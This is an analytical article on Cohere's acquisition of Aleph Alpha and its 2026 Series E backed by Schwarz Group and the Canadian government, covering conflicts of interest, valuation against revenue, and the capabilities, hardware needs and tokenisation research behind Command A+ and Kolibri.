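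Schwarz's direct stake in the combined company will probably be small. Its fifth of Aleph Alpha's 10 percent share would be 2 percent, worth about $400 million if the company is worth $20 billion. If all of the promised €500 million went into ordinary shares at that valuation, it would add about 3 percentage points. Andrulis's 28 percent of Aleph Alpha would likewise become almost 3 percent of Cohere. The real figures may differ because some of Aleph Alpha's investors may have the right to be paid before others.

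But the €500 million may not be an ordinary purchase of shares. The companies call it "structured financing", a broad term for funding with special conditions. It might be a loan that can convert into shares, or shares that guarantee their owner a minimum return, and Schwarz might pay it in stages. Patience describes it as "equity and research funding". The figure calls for caution because less than a quarter of Aleph Alpha's celebrated 2023 investment package turned out to be equity. The terms would show how much of the €500 million Cohere can spend freely and who would lose money first if the company did badly.

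These roles create several conflicts of interest, including one in the negotiations over the price. As far as is known, Andrulis and Aleph Alpha's other shareholders could gain from the deal only through their shares, so they wanted the largest possible part of the combined company. Schwarz wanted that too, but it also stood to gain a large customer for its cloud. Each extra percentage point for Aleph Alpha's shareholders was worth about $200 million, of which Schwarz would get only $40 million. Schwarz could therefore have accepted a lower price for Aleph Alpha in return for a good cloud contract, and the other shareholders would have borne most of the loss. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the other shareholders would have had reason to ask for an independent valuation or a separate vote. It is unclear whether they got either.

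The cloud contract raises a similar problem after the merger. Suppose STACKIT charges Cohere €1 million more than a competitor would. Schwarz gains €1 million as the cloud's owner and loses about €50,000 through a 5 percent stake in Cohere. Schwarz would profit from overcharging, so Cohere's other investors need someone without ties to Schwarz to negotiate the price.

Some of Schwarz's investment could also return to it as payments from Cohere to STACKIT for computing power. Cohere would get capital, STACKIT would get revenue, and both would appear to be growing faster than outside demand justified. It is not known whether the terms require Cohere to buy computing power from STACKIT.

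Other customers might also have concerns. A rival supermarket chain, for example, may hesitate to run its purchasing data through a cloud that belongs to the owner of Lidl, even with good technical protection.

Still, Cohere badly needs the cloud that Schwarz offers. It doesn't operate its own data centres, and a German-owned cloud meets Berlin's demand for infrastructure under European law much better than an American one would. Cohere also seems to have alternatives. It plans to run its software on infrastructure owned by companies such as Deutsche Telekom and its rival Mistral, according to the AFP story that appears as the University of Georgia's *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech*. Customers can also install Cohere's models on their own machines. If these alternatives work well, STACKIT cannot charge much more than they cost, and the conflict over cloud prices becomes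 fairly minor.

The German government also has a conflict of interest, because it promoted the deal and intended to buy from the company, while German authorities may have had to decide whether to allow the deal. The April announcement contains no government order, and the company will earn nothing from the government's intention to buy until a ministry signs a contract. It therefore seems premature for The Next Web to call the government's role as anchor customer the deal's "most significant structural feature".

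### Approvals and closing

The deal needed the consent of both companies' shareholders and of the authorities. The April announcement didn't name the authorities, but the obvious candidates are competition regulators, which can examine mergers above certain sizes, and Germany, which can review purchases of German companies by buyers from outside the EU. By September, Cohere described the deal as "subject to final regulatory approvals". The word "final" suggests that some approvals had already been granted. Riehl reported that the companies expected to close later in the year.

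On 13 November, Cohere announced that it had bought AISLE, a cybersecurity company, and hired the team behind cubic, which makes code-review software. It said it had "completed four strategic M&A transactions this year", counting Aleph Alpha and Reliant AI as the other two. If "completed" is meant literally, the purchase of Aleph Alpha closed between 16 September and 13 November.

The merger has probably closed, but the evidence is thin. Cohere described it as "completed" in an announcement about other companies, where the link for Aleph Alpha leads to the September news of the signing. By contrast, Cohere explicitly announced the "completion of our acquisition" of AISLE. There seems to be no separate closing notice for Aleph Alpha and no published decision from a regulator, which is odd for a deal that two governments had promoted heavily. Cohere may have used "completed" loosely to include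 a signed agreement.

A German limited company such as Aleph Alpha has to file a new list of shareholders with the public commercial register when its owners change, so a list naming Cohere would confirm that the purchase had gone through.

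## Cohere's 2026 funding round and the Canadian government's investment

On 29 October 2026 Cohere announced the first close of its Series E. In a first close, a company signs up the investors who have already agreed and keeps looking for more. Cohere is aiming for up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion), more than three times everything it had raised before. Sacra's *Cohere*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists $970 million of funding up to 2024, and Cohere raised another $600 million in 2025.

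Schwarz Group is leading the round with the €500 million (about $600 million) that it promised in April. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) lists three new investors: the Canadian government, the investment firm Bullhound Capital and Bell Ventures, which belongs to the telephone company Bell. Nvidia, Inovia Capital and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before.

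The amounts committed are public for only two of these investors. Canada will put in up to C$1.6 billion ($1.14 billion), which together with Schwarz's money makes $1.74 billion, or 35 percent of the target. Cohere declined to say how much the others had promised, but its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". If he meant more than half of $5 billion, the other investors must have committed at least $760 million between them. Telecompaper's headline, *Cohere raises CAD 7 bln from Canadian govt, Schwarz, BCE*, is premature, since C$7 billion is the most Cohere hopes to raise.

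### One price, two valuations

Cohere values itself at C$35.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported a valuation of US$20.5 billion, or about C$28.7 billion. The difference of about C$7 billion is the new money raised in the round, which only Cohere's figure includes.

The exchange rate is easy to check. Chang (2026), in *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*, converts Canada's C$1.6 billion into $1.14 billion, which makes a US dollar worth about C$1.40. At that rate the figures match exactly:

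| | $ billion | C$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere before the round | 20.5 | 28.7 |
| New money, if Cohere reaches its target | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Cohere after the round | 25.5 | 35.7 |

The C$35.7 billion valuation is post-money, and it includes money that Cohere may not have raised yet. If the round stopped at C$3.5 billion, the post-money valuation would be C$32.2 billion, although the price per share would be the same. If Cohere reaches its fundraising target, the new investors will own just under 20 percent of the company.

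The round also gives some support to the $20 billion valuation that newspapers reported in April, but that support is weaker because most of the investors could benefit in other ways. Schwarz sells cloud services to Cohere and was one of Aleph Alpha's main shareholders. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, Bell Canada is a Cohere customer, and the Canadian government wants jobs and computing power at home. Inovia and Prosperity7 already owned shares, which a higher valuation makes more valuable on paper. Bullhound seems to be the only new investor on the list whose only interest is a return on its money. The others may also have judged the price carefully, but they could overpay somewhat and still benefit.

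### What Canada gets for C$1.6 billion

The Prime Minister of Canada (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, describes the money as a commercial equity investment. Canada will receive shares, so it gains if Cohere grows and can lose its whole investment if Cohere fails. The government had earlier awarded Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing power, but that kind of subsidy doesn't give taxpayers a share of later profits.

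If Canada pays the full C$1.6 billion at the same price as other investors, it will own about 4.5 percent of Cohere, or 5 percent if the round stops at half its target. The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada invested in Cohere in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025), although Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, treats public ownership as new.

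An ordinary 5 percent stake would not let Canada block a sale of Cohere or a move abroad. Canada would need special rights, such as a veto or a board seat, and nobody outside the deal knows whether it has them. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, which negotiated for the government, declined to disclose the terms.

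The government did publish what Cohere promised in return. The company will keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters. By 2030, it will create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) to additional computing infrastructure there. It will also fund research partnerships, create opportunities for students and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, though the government gave no amounts for these.

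Cohere expected the merged company to have just over 1,000 employees, so it would have to nearly double in size through technical hiring in Canada alone to keep its jobs promise.

The promise about computing is probably easier to keep. A company that trains its own models has to spend heavily on computing anyway, and C$1.7 billion is about a quarter of what Cohere hopes to raise. The government mainly gained a say in where the machines will be located. It hasn't explained what "additional" means, or whether machines bought with the earlier C$240 million count towards the total.

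Cohere had said before the merger that it would remain Canadian-owned, but the government's published list of commitments covers only incorporation and headquarters. An American company could buy Cohere, keep it as a Canadian subsidiary run from Toronto and still meet those commitments. The list also includes nothing about keeping the models and other intellectual property in Canada. The unpublished terms may cover both ownership and intellectual property.

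Canada will pay in stages, with regular reports on Cohere's progress. The government can presumably withhold a payment if Cohere falls behind, and the announcement suggests no other penalty. Canada therefore has the most leverage at the start and very little after the last payment. Even before then, withholding money would be awkward, because if Cohere misses its hiring target it may well be short of money, and refusing to pay would reduce the value of the government's own shares.

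Some of these promises could also cause friction with the German government, which wanted development work done in Germany. Cohere has given Canada hiring and spending targets with a deadline, so if money runs short, its managers have a clear reason to protect the Canadian jobs first, unless the German safeguards include equally firm commitments.

### The price against the business

Cohere reported that its annual recurring revenue (ARR) grew by more than 165 percent in the year to the end of September 2026. The closest figure for a year earlier is the $150 million in annualised revenue that the company announced on 20 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere to Offer Secondary Sale of Employee Shares* (2025). Cohere's ARR in September 2026 was therefore probably about $398 million ($150 million × 2.65).

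That is a minimum only if ARR had already reached $150 million by the end of September 2025, three weeks before the announcement. ARR may have been slightly lower then, but it was very probably above $100 million, the figure reported in May 2025 according to BetaKit's *Aidan Gomez says Cohere could IPO “soon” as company holds secondary sale*. Using $100 million gives a safe but unrealistically low minimum of $265 million for 2026.

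| Date | ARR, $ million |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | 22 |
| End of 2024 | 62 |
| May 2025 | 100 |
| October 2025 | 150 |
| End of 2025 | 240 |
| September 2026 | about 398 (derived) |

The first figure is from Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* and the second is from Sacra's profile of the company. *Cohere Boosts Revenue Pace to $70 Million on Overseas Growth*, by Victor, Mascarenhas and Muppidi, puts the second figure at $70 million instead.

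Cohere's growth seems to have slowed a lot in 2026. ARR rose from $62 million to $240 million during 2025, an average of 40 percent a quarter. Growing from $240 million to $398 million in the next nine months requires only 18 percent a quarter. If ARR had been $170 million in September 2025, the 2026 rate would still be only 23 percent. The slowdown isn't visible in the annual growth rate of 165 percent because that figure includes the end of 2025, when Cohere added $90 million in about ten weeks.

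The growth rates reported for 2025 also need some caution. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* relays a CNBC report, based on an investor memo, that growth exceeded 50 percent from quarter to quarter throughout the year. That can't be true of ARR, because four quarters of 50 percent growth would have turned $62 million into $314 million, well above the $240 million in the same memo.

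With an estimate of ARR, it's possible to work out how many dollars investors paid for each dollar of yearly subscriptions:

| Assumption | Valuation, $ billion | ARR, $ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing business, most likely ARR | 20.5 | 398 | 52 |
| Including $5 billion of new money | 25.5 | 398 | 64 |
| Adding about $50 million for Aleph Alpha | 20.5 | 448 | 46 |
| ARR unchanged from May to September 2025 | 20.5 | 265 | 77 |

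The first row is the fairest test of the business because Cohere didn't earn the cash it raised in the round. The third row matters if the $20.5 billion includes Aleph Alpha. Cohere's growth figure probably excludes Aleph Alpha's revenue, since the two companies signed their agreement only two weeks before the end of September.

A year earlier, Sacra calculated a ratio of about 47 from a valuation of $7 billion and ARR of $150 million. The $7 billion probably included the $600 million that Cohere had just raised, so the comparable 2026 ratio is 64, or 57 with Aleph Alpha's revenue included. Investors paid roughly 20 to 40 percent more for each dollar of ARR than in 2025, although growth had slowed.

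Whether that is too much depends mostly on how long Cohere can keep growing. Suppose investors eventually value it at ten times its ARR, which would still be generous for a mature software company. Cohere would then need about $2.55 billion of ARR to be worth $25.5 billion, more than six times its current ARR. It would get there in just under three years if ARR grew 18 percent a quarter, or in about five years at 10 percent. Investors who bought at the October price would then hold shares worth only what they paid, or less if Cohere had issued more shares in the meantime.

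Cohere's costs make the price look somewhat better. BetaKit reports an average gross margin of 70 percent for 2025, meaning that Cohere spent 30 cents of each dollar of sales on delivering the product. Sacra attributes this to private deployments, which bring in about 85 percent of Cohere's revenue and spare it the cost of the machines. But gross margin usually leaves out the cost of training models and most salaries. Cohere plans to spend part of the new money on computing for training, so its total costs could rise much faster than one would expect from the margin.

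Cohere reports 300 customers, 20 times as many as a year before, which implies that it had 15 then. Those 15 would have paid an average of $10 million each to produce that year's ARR of $150 million, while 300 customers would now pay about $1.3 million each to produce $398 million. Cohere may have had a few very large contracts and then signed hundreds of smaller ones, but more likely it counts only some of the businesses that pay it, perhaps those using North, its platform for AI assistants. In either case, the twentyfold increase is a poor guide to revenue, which grew less than threefold.

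Cohere also depended more on American buyers than its message of independence might suggest. According to Sacra, the United States still accounted for 55 percent of its revenue in late 2025, down from about 85 percent less than a year earlier. Some of those customers presumably want privacy rather than protection from the US government. Selling to them makes Cohere less dependent on governments, but it also means investors can't treat its past growth as proof of demand for sovereign AI.

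### The case for a champion

Gomez argues that democracies should concentrate their money on a few "champions". He told Nolan that some countries will lack parts of an AI industry at home and should rely on several partners for them. "If we try to spread our resources, it just won't work," he said. Training a competitive model has a high minimum cost, and ten developers that split the money equally may all fall short of it.

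He also warns against relying on one supplier, comparing it to a single point of failure in a computer system. The two ideas are compatible if several allied countries support several champions, but less so within Canada, where a government that directs its money to Cohere makes Cohere the single point of failure.

On the day of the first close, Cohere's three founders published a post called *Who gets to build the frontier for AI*. Telecompaper says the company aims to build frontier models as an alternative to those of the leading American and Chinese companies. This is more ambitious than selling secure software around adequate models. It strengthens the argument for public money, because Cohere clearly needs more capital to compete at the frontier, but it also makes the investment riskier. A ministry that wants to search its own files may not need a frontier model, and $5 billion also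 has to cover new products and expansion on several continents.

Canada's ministers worry more about losing companies to other countries. In *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026), AI minister Evan Solomon discusses the chip designers Taalas and Tenstorrent as examples of Canadian AI companies "being acquired or fleeing south" and says his job is to give such companies reasons to stay. A large public investment does this directly by letting Cohere raise money without accepting an owner who wants to move it to California. Prime Minister Mark Carney also argues on security grounds that businesses and governments gain more control over sensitive data if a domestic supplier can grow large enough to serve them.

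The government can reasonably answer the charge that its investment is simply a subsidy by pointing out that it is buying shares alongside private investors, so taxpayers profit if Cohere does well. Cohere doesn't have to become a frontier lab for them to profit. If the company's value doubled without further dilution, Canada's stake would be worth C$3.2 billion.

### The critics

*Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (Scott, 2026) calls the commitment probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company. It is three times the size of a federal fund meant to invest in growing technology companies. The same money could have bought smaller stakes in dozens of these companies, and policy experts have asked whether the government should pick winners at all.

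The critics can point to Aleph Alpha, which German politicians promoted as a national champion not long before it gave up trying to match the best models. Supporters of Cohere could correctly answer that the German state gave Aleph Alpha praise instead of capital. Cohere is also a much safer choice, with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Even so, the German politicians had little idea which company would succeed.

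The Conservative MP Adam Chambers asks what gap in private funding the government was trying to fill. If the terms were attractive, he told McIntyre, private investors should have supplied the money, and Canada has very large pension funds. At least one of them, the Public Sector Pension Investment Board, had already invested in Cohere, but the published lists of Series E investors don't include it.

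If private investors would have paid the same price, Cohere didn't need public money, and if they wouldn't have, the government may be overpaying. Overpaying is a real possibility at 52 times annual recurring revenue, with growth slowing. The private investors' participation is limited reassurance because many of them do other business with Cohere.

In return for its investment, Canada was promised jobs, computing infrastructure and a headquarters that stays in the country. These benefits, which private investors don't want, could justify paying a little too much for the shares. But the deal's value then depends on whether Canada can enforce the promises, and those terms are secret. Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, has asked what happens if someone buys Cohere or the company misses its targets. Without an answer, it's impossible to say whether taxpayers got a good deal.

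Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group, complains in a remark quoted by Soltys that Ottawa will own and fund the companies it buys from and regulates. The conflict between owning and buying is larger than one might expect from a 4.5 percent stake. Suppose a department signs a subscription worth C$10 million a year. If investors still value Cohere at 52 times its ARR, the order adds C$520 million to the company's value, and the government's share of that is about C$23 million. On paper, the government gains more than twice the software's annual cost, whether or not civil servants find it useful.

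The investment raises a similar problem for regulation. The government funds the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which works with Cohere, and it also profits if Cohere's products sell. The institute's staff may be independent, but a critical finding about Cohere's models would now cost the public money.

The government has promised regular reporting on Cohere's commitments, but it hasn't shown how it will keep its interests as an investor out of its purchasing decisions. Separating the two roles would help. A state-owned corporation negotiated the investment, and if it also manages the shares, the officials who choose software needn't know or care what the shares are worth. Open tenders and publishing the terms would also help.

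The stake also matters to a German ministry buying from Cohere. The company was already subject to Canadian courts, and now the Canadian government has a financial interest in it and possibly special rights. Canada is a close ally, and its government cannot access an air-gapped installation in Berlin. But a buyer that wants a supplier free of foreign government involvement would have to ask what rights come with the stake, as the Conservatives in Ottawa are doing.

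More deals of this kind seem likely. Finance minister François-Philippe Champagne has called Cohere the "poster child" for government investment and expects the state to play a larger part in creating domestic champions (Nichols, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*). Solomon has said Cohere won't be the last company in which Ottawa takes a stake.

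## What the combined company sells and how capable it is

Cohere sells language models, search tools and North, a platform that combines them into an assistant for office work. Aleph Alpha adds its own assistant software and Kolibri, a new model for German and English. Their products overlap because both companies design for customers who want to run AI on their own machines.

### A question inside a bank

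Royal Bank of Canada and Cohere teamed up to develop a version of North that connects AI models to the bank's policy and procedure documents, according to Constellation Research's *Cohere launches North, aims to be an AI agent workspace*. An adviser at a bank with such a system could ask it, for example, whether a customer moving abroad can keep a mortgage.

Before anyone asks a question, a model called Embed reads the bank's documents and turns each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar numbers. When the adviser types the question, Embed converts it in the same way, and the search system, Compass, looks for the passages whose numbers are closest, so it can find a paragraph about "non-resident borrowers" even though the adviser never used those words. The search also has to leave out documents the adviser isn't allowed to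 read. Otherwise, the assistant could show the adviser a colleague's personnel file, even if no data leaves the bank.

This first search is fast but crude, so a model called Rerank compares the question with each passage and puts the most relevant ones first. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the search finds 100 passages of 500 tokens each, passing them all to the language model means processing 50,000 tokens. Passing only the top five reduces that to 2,500, which costs much less and leaves less irrelevant text to mislead the model.

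Command, Cohere's language model, then writes an answer from these passages and cites them, so the adviser can check the rule itself. The adviser sees all this through North, which can also act on the answer. Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available* lists automated workflows, document and report creation, and connections to Outlook, SharePoint and Salesforce. The adviser could ask North to draft a letter to the customer and save it in the right folder. The version dated 5 October 2026 handles multi-step tasks better and lets administrators cap each user's spending, according to Cohere's *North 2*.

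If the bank runs everything on its own machines, the question, the passages and the answer stay there. Cohere never sees the data, as EMARKETER's *Cohere launches private AI platform for sensitive enterprise data* points out. "We can deploy literally on a GPU in a closet," Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst said, referring to the kind of chip that runs AI models. The bank also becomes responsible for the records, including whatever North stores from earlier conversations, and has to decide how long to keep them and who can read them.

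Almost all of this can run on an air-gapped site, because North comes with both the language models and the search models. The exceptions are connections to online services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, which the bank would have to replace with internal systems. Cohere's Model Vault is also unsuitable because Cohere manages it. North 2 accepts models from other developers, but offline the bank can use only those it has been able to download.

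### How many chips the model needs

The current Command model, Command A+, came out on 20 May 2026 and has 218 billion parameters. The bank's chips must hold all of them in memory. The calculation is simple:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes up two bytes. Rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits saves memory but can make the model worse. Cohere offers all three versions. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory and the newer B200 about 180 GB, so dividing the model's size by these figures and rounding up gives the smallest possible number of chips:

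| Version of Command A+ | Bytes per parameter | Memory, GB | H100 chips | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 436 | 6 | 3 |
| 8-bit | 1 | 218 | 3 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 109 | 2 | 1 |

The last row matches the minimum hardware in Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026), two H100s or one B200. The real model is somewhat larger than 109 GB because Cohere rounded only part of it to 4 bits and left the most sensitive parts at full precision, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*. If 20 billion parameters stayed at 16 bits, for example, the total would be 139 GB. That would still fit on two H100s but leave only about 20 GB for the text of the conversations. By Cohere's own assessment, the loss of quality from rounding is imperceptible.

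Command A+ is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many small sub-networks (the experts), only a few of which process each token. It uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters per token. This makes it faster and cheaper to run but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may require different experts.

The minimum also understates what a large bank would buy. VentureBeat reports a speed of 375 tokens per second, but according to a footnote, Cohere measured speed on a machine with eight B200 chips. One or two chips would be slower, and thousands of employees would have to share them. A bank that relies on the assistant would also need a spare machine.

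### When buying hardware pays off

An online service charges for each token, while the bank's own hardware costs nearly the same whether anyone uses it or not. Owning is therefore cheaper only above a certain volume:

break-even volume = fixed monthly cost ÷ (online price − own running cost)

The online price and the running cost are both per million tokens, so the result is in millions of tokens a month.

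In a hypothetical case, a bank buys a server for €360,000 and expects to use it for three years, which comes to €10,000 a month. Hosting, maintenance and part of an engineer's salary cost another €10,000 a month. The online service charges €2.50 per million tokens, while running them on the bank's own server costs €0.50 per million in extra electricity and usage fees. The bank saves €2 per million tokens, so it must process 10 billion tokens a month to recover the €20,000.

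If a typical question uses 10,000 tokens, including the passages the model reads, that is a million questions a month. A bank with 20,000 employees would reach that volume if each asked between two and three questions per working day, but a ministry with 500 employees would fall far short at the same rate.

The server must also be able to handle that volume. If employees ask all their questions during 21 eight-hour days, it has to process about 16,500 tokens per second on average and more at busy times. Most of these are input tokens, which take less time to process than output tokens. But if the bank needs a second server, its fixed costs and break-even volume both rise.

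Falling prices are a bigger risk, because the bank pays for the server upfront. If the online price has halved to €1.25 per million tokens a year after the purchase, the saving shrinks to €0.75 per million and the break-even volume rises to almost 27 billion tokens. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to own hardware unless usage is heavy and steady. The comparison hardly matters for work that must stay in the building, because the bank cannot use the online service for it.

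### What Aleph Alpha adds

Aleph Alpha's PhariaAI software, which runs on the STACKIT cloud or on customers' own machines, does much the same job as Cohere's North. Cohere hardly needs both in the long run, and North has more customers outside Germany. Aleph Alpha's experience with how German authorities work, which went into its Pharia Government Assistant, is harder to replace than the software.

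Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a capable model of its own, on 3 October 2026, less than three weeks after signing the agreement with Cohere. The company had given up competing with the largest models two years earlier. Kolibri is for companies and authorities that run AI on their own infrastructure, according to heise online's *KI aus Deutschland* (2026).

| | Command A+ | Kolibri |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, billion | 218 | 78.1 |
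| Parameters used per token, billion | 25 | 3.46 |
| Languages | 48 | 2 |
| Longest input, tokens | 128,000 | 262,000, tested up to 1 million |
| Minimum hardware | 1 B200 or 2 H100s | 1 B200 or 2 H100s |

Kolibri is also a mixture of experts, and an extreme one. Kumar (2026), in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, explains that in each layer a router picks six of 384 experts for each token, while one more expert works on every token. The model therefore does about a seventh as much computing per token as Command A+. It needs the same minimum hardware as Command A+ only because Aleph Alpha distributes it at 8 bits, not 4. At 8 bits it takes up 78 GB, which would just fit on one H100 but leave almost no room for the user's text.

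Kolibri also uses less memory than usual for long files. In 40 of its 50 layers, it attends to only the last 512 tokens, so memory use grows with the length of the text only in the other ten, according to Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026). Aleph Alpha trained the model to decline to answer when the documents it finds don't contain the answer. This is useful in a public authority, where an invented rule can do more harm than no answer.

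Aleph Alpha calls Kolibri sovereign because its own teams built it in Germany and trained it in Germany and Finland "with no foreign control". The label is mostly fair, but the company used 768 American Nvidia chips and several foreign models. Kumar reports that Google's Gemma 4 rephrased English training texts, a Mistral model rephrased German ones, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family in China helped judge the texts' quality. None of these companies can switch Kolibri off. The foreign models could have passed on some of their biases, though Aleph Alpha filtered the training data for political bias. A future export ban on chips would be more serious because it could prevent Aleph Alpha from training a successor.

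### Why long German words are expensive

Aleph Alpha's most original research is on how models divide text. Most models have a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which developers create before training. The usual method starts with single bytes (roughly, letters) and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words and words from other languages remain in pieces.

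This is a problem for German because it writes compounds as one word. A bank's credit check is a *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung*. A vocabulary created from English text might break it into ten pieces, such as K, redit, w, ür, dig, ke, its, pr, üf and ung. The model then runs its full calculation ten times for one word, while "credit check" would probably need two. The pieces also mean little by themselves, and a spelling mistake can produce completely different ones.

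A larger vocabulary helps only up to a point, since no list can include every possible compound word, and it also makes the model bigger. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the parts that handle its 128,000 tokens make up about 13 percent of all parameters.

Aleph Alpha's researchers first tried a method called T-Free, which builds the representation of a word from its characters. Neitemeier and colleagues place it among earlier approaches that either did not generate text or still needed a fixed vocabulary to do so. Their own design, the Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformer, removes the vocabulary completely and works in three steps:

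1. The system splits the text at spaces. A small model, the encoder, reads the bytes of each word and turns them into one list of numbers. *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung* has 24 letters and 26 bytes, because each ü takes up two, but it becomes a single unit.
2. The large main model, the backbone, processes these units and predicts a list of numbers for the next word. It runs once per word, however long the word is.
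3. Another small model, the decoder, spells out the predicted word byte by byte until it reaches a marker for the end of the word.

The saving depends on how many tokens the words would otherwise have produced. Neitemeier and colleagues estimate the computing needed for a text as follows:

- with a vocabulary: tokens × (backbone + vocabulary layers)
- without one: words × backbone + 2 × (bytes + words) × small model

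"Backbone", "vocabulary layers" and "small models" here mean the number of parameters in each. The English training data had about 69 words for every 100 tokens, and the researchers used the computation this saved to enlarge the backbone while keeping total computation the same. Their largest model had a backbone of 9.2 billion parameters and small models of 55 million, while the conventional model had 7 billion parameters. For 1,000 tokens of English, or about 690 words and 4,000 bytes, the first term is about 6,350 billion and the second about 520 billion, which together are close to the conventional model's 7,000 billion.

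In English, the two designs performed about equally well across 17 tests. The new one was clearly better on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and slightly worse on some science questions. It also handled messy text better. Putting questions in capital letters reduced the conventional model's accuracy three times as much as the new one's.

They then trained medium-sized versions of both English models further on German text. The model without a vocabulary trained 1.9 times faster, scored higher on German tests and lost less of its English ability. But this comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the conventional model's vocabulary was built only from English text. A vocabulary built from both languages would have split German words into fewer pieces.

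Aleph Alpha's Kolibri shows how much a better vocabulary can achieve without the new method. Its conventional vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is designed for German and English. Le Fil IA reports that a token covers 4.90 bytes of German text on average, compared with 4.35 for GPT-5, so Kolibri needs 11 percent fewer tokens for the same text. In English it needs about 2 percent more. The German saving is useful for a German ministry, but much smaller than the factor of 1.9 might suggest.

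The method has other drawbacks. Splitting at spaces doesn't suit Chinese, which has none between words, and may not suit computer code, although the researchers report promising results with a different rule. The larger backbone also takes up more memory. Aleph Alpha has released models built this way, but they use the backbone of Meta's Llama 3.1, according to *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*. The research may prove valuable to Cohere, which sells in 48 languages, but it isn't yet a reason to buy the company's products.

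### How large the capability gap is

There is little independent evidence about the two models. When Cohere launched Command A+ in May, it cited a score of 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agentic work, and claimed that this beat other leading open models. Comparing that score with a closed model's latest score would be misleading, because it was more than six months old by December and Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in its index.

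Cohere's other published results mostly compare the model with its predecessor, Command Reasoning. The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet* reports two of them. On a test in which the model acts as a customer service agent for a telephone company, the score rose from 37 to 85 percent. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 3 to 25 percent, so the model still failed three quarters of the tasks.

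Cohere's tests of the model inside North are harder to interpret. It reports that accuracy in answering questions from company files improved by 20 percent and spreadsheet analysis by 32 percent, but doesn't give the scores. A 20 percent improvement could mean a rise from 50 to 60 percent or from 75 to 90 percent. The model's score for using information from earlier conversations, which Cohere does give, rose from 39 to 54 percent. AI models graded all three tests.

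Kolibri's published scores come from Aleph Alpha. Kumar writes that Kolibri outscored every other model of its size that the company compared, in both German and English. It got 84.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 96 percent on a 2026 mathematics competition.

The comparison with Chinese open-weight models is more mixed. According to Le Fil IA, Kolibri matched Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token, on average across English agent tests. On a test of calling other software correctly, Kolibri scored 61.4 and the Qwen model 70.5. A newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored higher than Kolibri overall in both English (80.2) and German (79.9).

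That Qwen model uses all its parameters for every token, about eight times as many as Kolibri uses, so it needs much more computation. But at 8 bits it would take up only 27 GB of memory, around a third of what Kolibri needs. A small authority with a few dozen users and one modest chip might therefore prefer the Chinese model, while Kolibri is better suited to an organisation where thousands of people share the hardware. LeMagIT's *Kolibri : Aleph Alpha lance un LLM dédié aux organisations allemandes* (2026) also concludes that Kolibri isn't the best open-weight reasoning model. According to the article, the arguments for Kolibri are its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency.

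None of this directly measures how far Cohere's models are behind the best closed models, but Cohere's decisions suggest that the gap is significant. It let customers use other developers' models in North, and it is raising billions of dollars partly to train better models of its own.

### Where the gap matters

A moderately good model can answer the adviser's mortgage question if the search finds the right paragraph, but even the best model will probably give a poor answer if the search fails. A moderately good model can also summarise files, translate letters and sort applications. A bank can test this with a few hundred of its own questions, which would be more informative than any public benchmark.

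Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the result. It will complete a two-step task 90 percent of the time, but a 20-step task only 36 percent of the time. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right will complete the 20-step task 82 percent of the time. Two models can therefore seem equally good at answering questions but very different as agents. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

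Programming, security research and complicated financial analysis are tasks of this kind. Cohere is moving into them anyway. It has released a small coding model, described in *North Mini Code*, and bought companies that find security flaws and review code. The gap is likely to hurt most in security, since an attacker with a better model may find a flaw that the defender's model missed.

Command A+ is also weak at reading charts. It correctly answered 52.7 percent of the reasoning questions on CharXiv, a test that uses charts from scientific papers. A bank using it to read figures from graphs in an annual report would need to check those figures.

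Cohere replies that its customers care about more than capability. It says that progress in sovereign AI is a matter of performance, security and cost together, and that its goal is "not just stronger benchmarks". In November, it went further and argued that organisations "shouldn't have to choose between cutting-edge AI and control".

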